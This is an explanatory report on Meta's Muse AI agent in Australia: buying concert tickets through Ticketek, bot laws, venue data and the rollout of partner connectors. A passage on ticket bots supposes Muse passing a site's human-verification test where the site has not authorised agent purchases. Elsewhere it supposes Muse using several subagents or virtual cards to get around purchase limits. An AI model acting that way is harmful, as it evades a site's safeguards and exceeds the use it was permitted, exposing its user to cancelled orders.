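Suppose a father in Adelaide has asked Muse for four seats together for less than $600, and the sale opens at 10 am on a Friday. Ticketek tells customers to log in close to that time because a session that starts too early may time out and lose its place. Muse logs in at 9:55 and reaches the Lounge, the page where customers wait until there is room on the site. The page refreshes automatically, and customers are not supposed to refresh it themselves.

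Software is well suited to waiting in a queue. Ticketek advises against using multiple tabs or devices because it can slow access and interfere with the booking, so the father may not improve his chances by also queuing on his phone or by having Muse send several subagents, which it could in principle do. If the limit is four tickets and both he and Muse buy four, Ticketek may cancel any or all of the orders without notice. It looks for orders with the same name, email address, billing address or card number. A single-use virtual card would change the card number, but the other details would still match.

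Muse gets in at 10:23 and finds a row with five free seats. It can't take four of them, because Ticketek doesn't let buyers leave a single seat on its own. It also has to avoid seats for people with disabilities, which may look like the best ones left. A customer who buys an accessible ticket declares that somebody in the group needs it, and Ticketek can cancel orders it believes are improper.

Muse finds four suitable seats two rows back at $139.90 each. With a $9.50 service and handling fee, the total is $569.10. Ticketek shows the full fee before payment, so Muse may not know the exact amount to put in its approval request until it has chosen the seats. By then a timer is running. Ticketek doesn't say how long the timer lasts. Its rival Ticketmaster adjusts its own timer to demand, according to *Why is there a time limit for checking out*, so the limit there can vary between events.

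If the timer allows eight minutes and the father is in a meeting until 10:40, he loses the seats. This is a much bigger problem than in ordinary shopping, where an item such as a washing machine will usually still be available later in the day. The bank may add another delay. Ticketek's *Troubleshooting Website Errors and Booking Issues* mentions 3D Secure, an extra check by the card issuer during payment, which the father might have to complete himself. It is unclear whether he'd face this check with one of Link's virtual cards.

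Approving the purchase in advance would solve the timing problem. He could agree on Thursday night to any four seats together for up to $600, but Meta hasn't explained whether a user can approve a purchase before Muse has found the exact item. He would also be accepting seats he hasn't seen, and Ticketek doesn't give refunds when a customer's plans change. For now, he would need to have his phone ready at 10 am to approve the purchase himself.

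Muse could also misunderstand what happens after the purchase. General admission tickets carry seat numbers that Ticketek uses only for tracking, so a numbered ticket may be for standing room. Tickets may not arrive until 24 to 48 hours before the show, and Muse could mistake the delay for a failed order and buy them again.

Muse might be more useful for the slower parts of ticketing:

- **Combining orders.** Ticketek charges its service fee once per transaction and lets customers put several events in one basket. Muse could suggest buying two shows together to avoid a second fee. The saving matters most on cheap tickets: SBS News' *Geoff went to buy his daughter a ticket to the cricket* tells of a $5 child's ticket that cost less than its service fee.
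- **Looking again later.** Seats return to sale when other buyers' timers expire, and promoters sometimes release more. An agent can check back after a person has given up.
- **Entering ballots.** Some popular events use a draw, which removes the race altogether. Cricket Australia's *frequently asked questions* describes a ballot for a match ticketed through Ticketek, with a per-ticket application fee that unsuccessful applicants get back.
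- **Watching for date changes.** If an event moves to another date, the customer has to request a refund within four weeks of the notice or at least 72 hours before the event, whichever comes first. Muse could spot the email and warn him.

These are suggestions based on Ticketek's rules, and neither company has announced any of them.

### Is Muse a ticket bot?

Ticket companies have spent years fighting bots, the programs scalpers use to buy seats in bulk for resale at a profit. *Machine shall talk to machine …. And in other news (06.11.26)* (Chambers, 2026), a ticketing blogger's essay written partly to start a debate, considers purchases by AI agents alongside "bad bots", scalping and fraud. Like the retailers, Ticketek may struggle to tell a customer's agent from a hostile bot.

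Ticketek's terms of sale don't mention automated buying, but they incorporate a separate set of website terms. The terms for Ticketek's British site forbid customers to use "any robot, spider or other device or process" for unauthorised purposes. If they break this rule, Ticketek can cancel their tickets without a refund. The Australian wording may differ. If it is similar, the partnership should authorise Muse, at least for whatever the two companies have agreed. The agreement could cover searches but not purchases, so it would be safer for a fan to wait until Ticketek confirms that Muse may buy tickets before letting it try in its browser.

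Australia regulates ticket bots state by state. New South Wales, South Australia and Western Australia have bans that broadly target software that bypasses a ticket site's security to buy tickets against the site's terms. Victoria and Queensland have concentrated on resale prices for particular events or venues. The American BOTS Act of 2016 prohibits automated software that bypasses purchase limits or security measures, according to ConductAtlas, a site that analyses companies' terms.

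These laws don't seem to be aimed at an agent that waits in the Lounge, uses its owner's account and stays within the ticket limit. With Ticketek's permission, its legal position is stronger still. The law is less clear when a site hasn't agreed to let Muse buy tickets and requires visitors to prove they are human. If Muse passes that test in its browser, it is arguably getting around a security measure, even if it is buying only one ticket for one fan. It is also unclear whether the fan or Meta would be responsible, and no Australian court is known to have decided the question.

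A purchase can be legal and still break a company's rules. ConductAtlas notes that Ticketmaster's contractual ban on "automated means" may be broader than the American law. Muse is allowed to compare seats through Ticketmaster's connector, but that doesn't settle whether it may also buy them through the website.

Even with permission, Muse could trigger Ticketek's checks, as the company says it monitors its systems for suspicious or bulk buying. If thousands of fans use agents to buy tickets to the same concert, thousands of browsers will connect from Meta's data centres at 10 am, which looks a lot like an attack. A good connector would show Ticketek that each browser represents a different customer. It would also have to keep Muse in the same queue as everyone else. Ticketmaster tells Australian fans that its queue can't be skipped, and people without an agent would reasonably object if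 either company made an exception for Muse.

Selling a spare ticket is riskier than buying one. Ticketek bans resale at a premium without written consent from both Ticketek and the event's seller, and it may cancel a ticket that breaks the rule. A user who tells Muse to get the best price for a spare ticket could end up with a cancelled ticket and an angry buyer. Muse would need to check the resale rules before negotiating.

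### The "richer data" for venues

In arguing for the partnership, Karen Chapple says easier booking gives venues and content owners "stronger demand, richer data and more ways to reach audiences", according to Dynamic Business. The claim about demand is most plausible for shows with empty seats, because Muse could recommend them to people who had never heard of them. Stadium shows that already sell out within minutes would gain little from extra demand.

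She didn't say what the data would be. Ticketek already collects a good deal of information about its buyers, and one version of its *Privacy Policy* allows venue operators, promoters, sponsors and sporting clubs to use it for operational purposes. Ticketek's parent company, TEG, says in *We Respect Your Privacy* that it may also combine personal information with information from third parties. Chapple may have meant only that more bookings would produce more of these records.

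The requests people make before they buy, including those that don't lead to a sale, would be the more valuable addition. A parent might tell Muse, "Find something for a six-year-old on Saturday, finished by 3 pm, under $40 each, with a wheelchair space." On a website, the same parent might type only "kids shows". If Muse shared such requests in full, a theatre could learn that it was losing families because it had no early matinee.

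But Muse may send Ticketek only a date, a city and a category. Ticketek could then get poorer data than it does from its own site, where it can see which events people look at before they choose. Neither company has disclosed how much of a request Muse will share, or whether Ticketek will send anything back to Meta beyond listings and bookings.

The details that help a venue most can also be the most private. A request for a wheelchair space may reveal a disability, and a free Companion Card ticket requires the number of a card issued to someone with a significant, permanent disability. Ticketek needs that information to complete the booking, but a promoter planning next year's program needs only anonymous counts, such as the number of families who asked for an early matinee.

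## The order in which the connections arrive

Meta announced no order for the nine local connections. Dynamic Business reports that Meta promised the partners' features would roll out progressively, some of them after the launch, but it gives no date for any partner. The partners are listed alphabetically, except that SWEAT comes before ShopBack, so the list doesn't indicate which connections will arrive first.

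### What Australians could use on launch day

Muse's own apps and features were the most likely to be available, and Dynamic Business describes real-time voice and Spaces as live. Meta also said Australians could link the general connectors, such as Gmail and OpenTable.

The promise about local features is harder to interpret. If some were to arrive after the launch, others were presumably ready on the day, but Meta didn't say which. Because Meta referred to features, one company's connection could also arrive in parts. Domain, for instance, could offer listings first and suburb summaries months later. Meta may also release a feature to a small share of users first, as software companies often do, so two people in the same house could see different connectors.

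The Singapore launch suggests that "progressively" can include connections that are ready immediately. AsiaOne's *Meta rolls out Muse AI agent in Singapore* (2026), a reprint of Koh's Straits Times article, lists ShopBack among eight apps that people there would be able to connect progressively. Yet ShopBack announced its connector, with instructions for using it, on the day Muse opened in Singapore.

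The launch coverage contains no reason for the staging, either from Meta or from any of the nine Australian partners.

### The status of each partner

In the table below, "working" would mean that a test, a user's report or a company's instructions show that Australians can use the connection. "Announced" means that Meta or the partner has only promised it. "Unclear" means there is some sign that the connection is already open but no confirmation that Australians can use it, so it is a more hopeful label than "announced".

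| Partner | Status in Australia | Latest evidence | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canva | Unclear | Paul lists Muse among the assistants in which people already use Canva | Late November |
| Domain | Announced | Launch statement | 18 November |
| Kogan | Announced | Constantin lists it among the partners whose features will follow | 20 November |
| MECCA | Announced | Launch statement | 18 November |
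| Officeworks | Announced | Constantin lists it with Kogan; its own statement speaks of "exploring" | 20 November |
| realestate.com.au | Unclear | Launch statement begins with "Now" | 18 November |
| ShopBack | Unclear | Connector announced in Singapore on 28 October; launch statement for Australia | 18 November |
| SWEAT | Announced | Launch statement, which doesn't mention Muse | 18 November |
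| Ticketek | Announced | Launch statement | 18 November |

There isn't enough evidence to count any of the nine connections as working, though some may well be. For most, the latest evidence dates from the launch, and a connector could have opened since then without press coverage.

Jonathan Swift of REA Group came closest to announcing a finished product when he said that Australians can "now" find their next home with Muse's help. But companies usually write launch quotations in advance, and "now" could refer to Muse's arrival in Australia. Swift's sentence would also be true if Muse just opened realestate.com.au in its browser.

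The executives' wording can't establish an order, either. Domain's Jason Pellegrino also used the present tense, saying that Muse "can help people get going" on their search for a home. But how confident an executive sounds may not reflect whether the company's connector is ready.

Canva and ShopBack already connect to Muse abroad, so neither should have to build its Australian connection from scratch, although ShopBack would need to supply Australian shops and cashback rates.

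Australians can check which services their own app offers, probably in Settings, where users of the European version add and disconnect them (Faisal, 2026, *Meta Launches Its Muse AI Agent Across the EU*). If Kogan is listed there, it has a connector, though the listing doesn't show how well the connector works.

If a partner doesn't appear, it may be working with Meta in another way. GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026) reports that customers of some British partners can connect an account, which lets Muse retrieve a booking or reorder something. With other partners, Muse uses the retailer's website. If Meta has taken the same mixed approach in Australia, some of the nine partners may never get their own connector.

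Users may be able to tell the difference by opening a view of the session from Muse's browser controls. If they ask for a desk from Officeworks and see Muse clicking through the shop's pages, they will know it is using the website.

### Muse's release by country

Muse launched in the European Union 90 days after its launch in the United States. Meta's EU announcement, *Meet Muse* (2026), is dated 7 December, and Vegvari (2026) reported the rollout the same day in *Meta's Muse AI Agent Expands to the European Union*. The date for Singapore is just as firm, since Hutchinson (2026) reported that launch on the day it happened in *Meta's Muse AI agents are now available to users in Singapore*.

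| Date in 2026 | Place | Evidence for the date |
|---|---|---|
| 8 September | United States | Axios reported the launch that day |
| 18 September | Canada | Meta's post on X, quoted by Blake |
| 23 October | Japan | AsiaOne |
| 28 October | Singapore | AsiaOne and Hutchinson |
| 17 or 18 November | Australia | Constantin gives the 17th; Dynamic Business published its report on the 18th |
| 23 or 24 November | United Kingdom | GeekRadar reported it on the morning of the 24th |
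| By 7 December | Brazil | Faisal lists it among the earlier launches, without a date |
| 7 December | European Union | Meta and Vegvari |

The 23rd is possible for Britain because Faisal puts the EU launch two weeks after the British one, which may be a rounded figure.

For Canada, Meta's own post on the day is better evidence than the date of 8 September that AsiaOne mentions in passing.

Countries that got Muse early haven't always had its features first. Canada was the second country to get Muse, but *Meta’s Muse Gets Real-Time Voice and Expressive Avatars, Not in Canada Yet* (Blake, 2026) reported that the Canadian App Store still didn't offer it on 5 November, almost seven weeks after the launch there. Australians got Muse two months later than Canadians, but had an iOS version from the start.

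### How other countries got their local partners

In the United States, Meta launched Muse first and added some of the shopping features later. On 1 October, more than three weeks after the launch, Kitson (2026) reported in *Meta’s Muse will soon be able to complete purchases for users* that Muse would soon be able to place orders at online shops that use Shopify. Juozas Kaziukėnas had already found a Shopify checkout mode in Muse's code on launch day. Code for a feature can therefore exist well before the company is ready to offer it, so a partner's name in the Australian app's code does not prove that the connection works.

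Seven weeks after the launch, some large American companies were still deciding how to treat agents. AsiaOne reported on 28 October that Walmart would soon let customers create separate profiles for their agents, so that Walmart could tell an agent's purchases from the customer's own. JPMorgan Chase, Delta Air Lines and Amtrak, like Amazon, were blocking outside agents.

From the start, Meta had eight named partners in Singapore, nine in Australia and 14 in Britain. ShopBack is the only company on both the Singaporean and Australian lists.

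The biggest gap in the Australian list is travel. Singapore has Singapore Airlines, Agoda, Klook and Trip.com, and Britain has easyJet, Jet2 and Trainline. None of the nine Australian partners is an airline, a hotel group or a travel agency, although Will Easton used planning and booking a holiday to promote Muse to Australians. ShopBack partly fills the gap with cashback on travel. For a flight, Muse would otherwise have to use its browser or a connector from outside the local list.

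Muse also has no supermarket connection in Australia, while in Britain it connects to Sainsbury's and Ocado. Business Quarter reports that a Sainsbury's customer can set a budget, dietary requirements or a meal plan, and Muse then fills a basket using the supermarket's products and promotions. It can take into account Nectar Prices, the discounts for members of the shop's loyalty scheme. The order goes through the checkout at Sainsbury's, which remains responsible for delivery, changes, cancellations and customer service.

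Kogan, MECCA and Officeworks have given Australians nothing as specific.

It is less clear when Europeans will get their local partners. Faisal first writes that local shopping and travel partners will follow, then that Muse launches with general connectors "alongside local partner brands and retailers in each market". Both could be true if only some partners were ready. The article names no European partner, so Australians had a more definite list on their first day.

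A regulator was also more closely involved in Britain. Business Quarter reports that the Competition and Markets Authority, which enforces consumer law there, held talks with Meta before the launch, and that Meta changed its terms and conditions as a result. The authority and three other British regulators have set up a shared way for people to report problems with Muse and similar agents. It is unclear whether Meta made the same changes to its terms for Australians.

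### How long Meta's earlier promises took

Meta's record on other features gives a rough idea of how long Australians might wait. When Muse launched in the United States, Meta (2026) described Shop Pay as "coming soon". Ten weeks later, it was among the connectors listed for Australia, and by 24 November GeekRadar was describing it as available to British shoppers. Purchases at Shopify shops were described as coming "soon" on 1 October and were on the Australian list about seven weeks later.

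Voice arrived in Australia much faster. Meta began adding it in the United States on 5 November, and Dynamic Business described it as live in Australia 13 days later.

If the local features took as long as Shop Pay, the last of them would arrive by late January 2027. That is probably optimistic, because this small sample includes only promises that Meta has already kept. Meta has yet to release the fully encrypted version of Muse it promised in September, or to add support for its glasses in Australia. The examples also come from Meta and Shopify, two large software companies, so they are a poor guide to how quickly a cosmetics retailer or a ticket seller will finish its part of the work.
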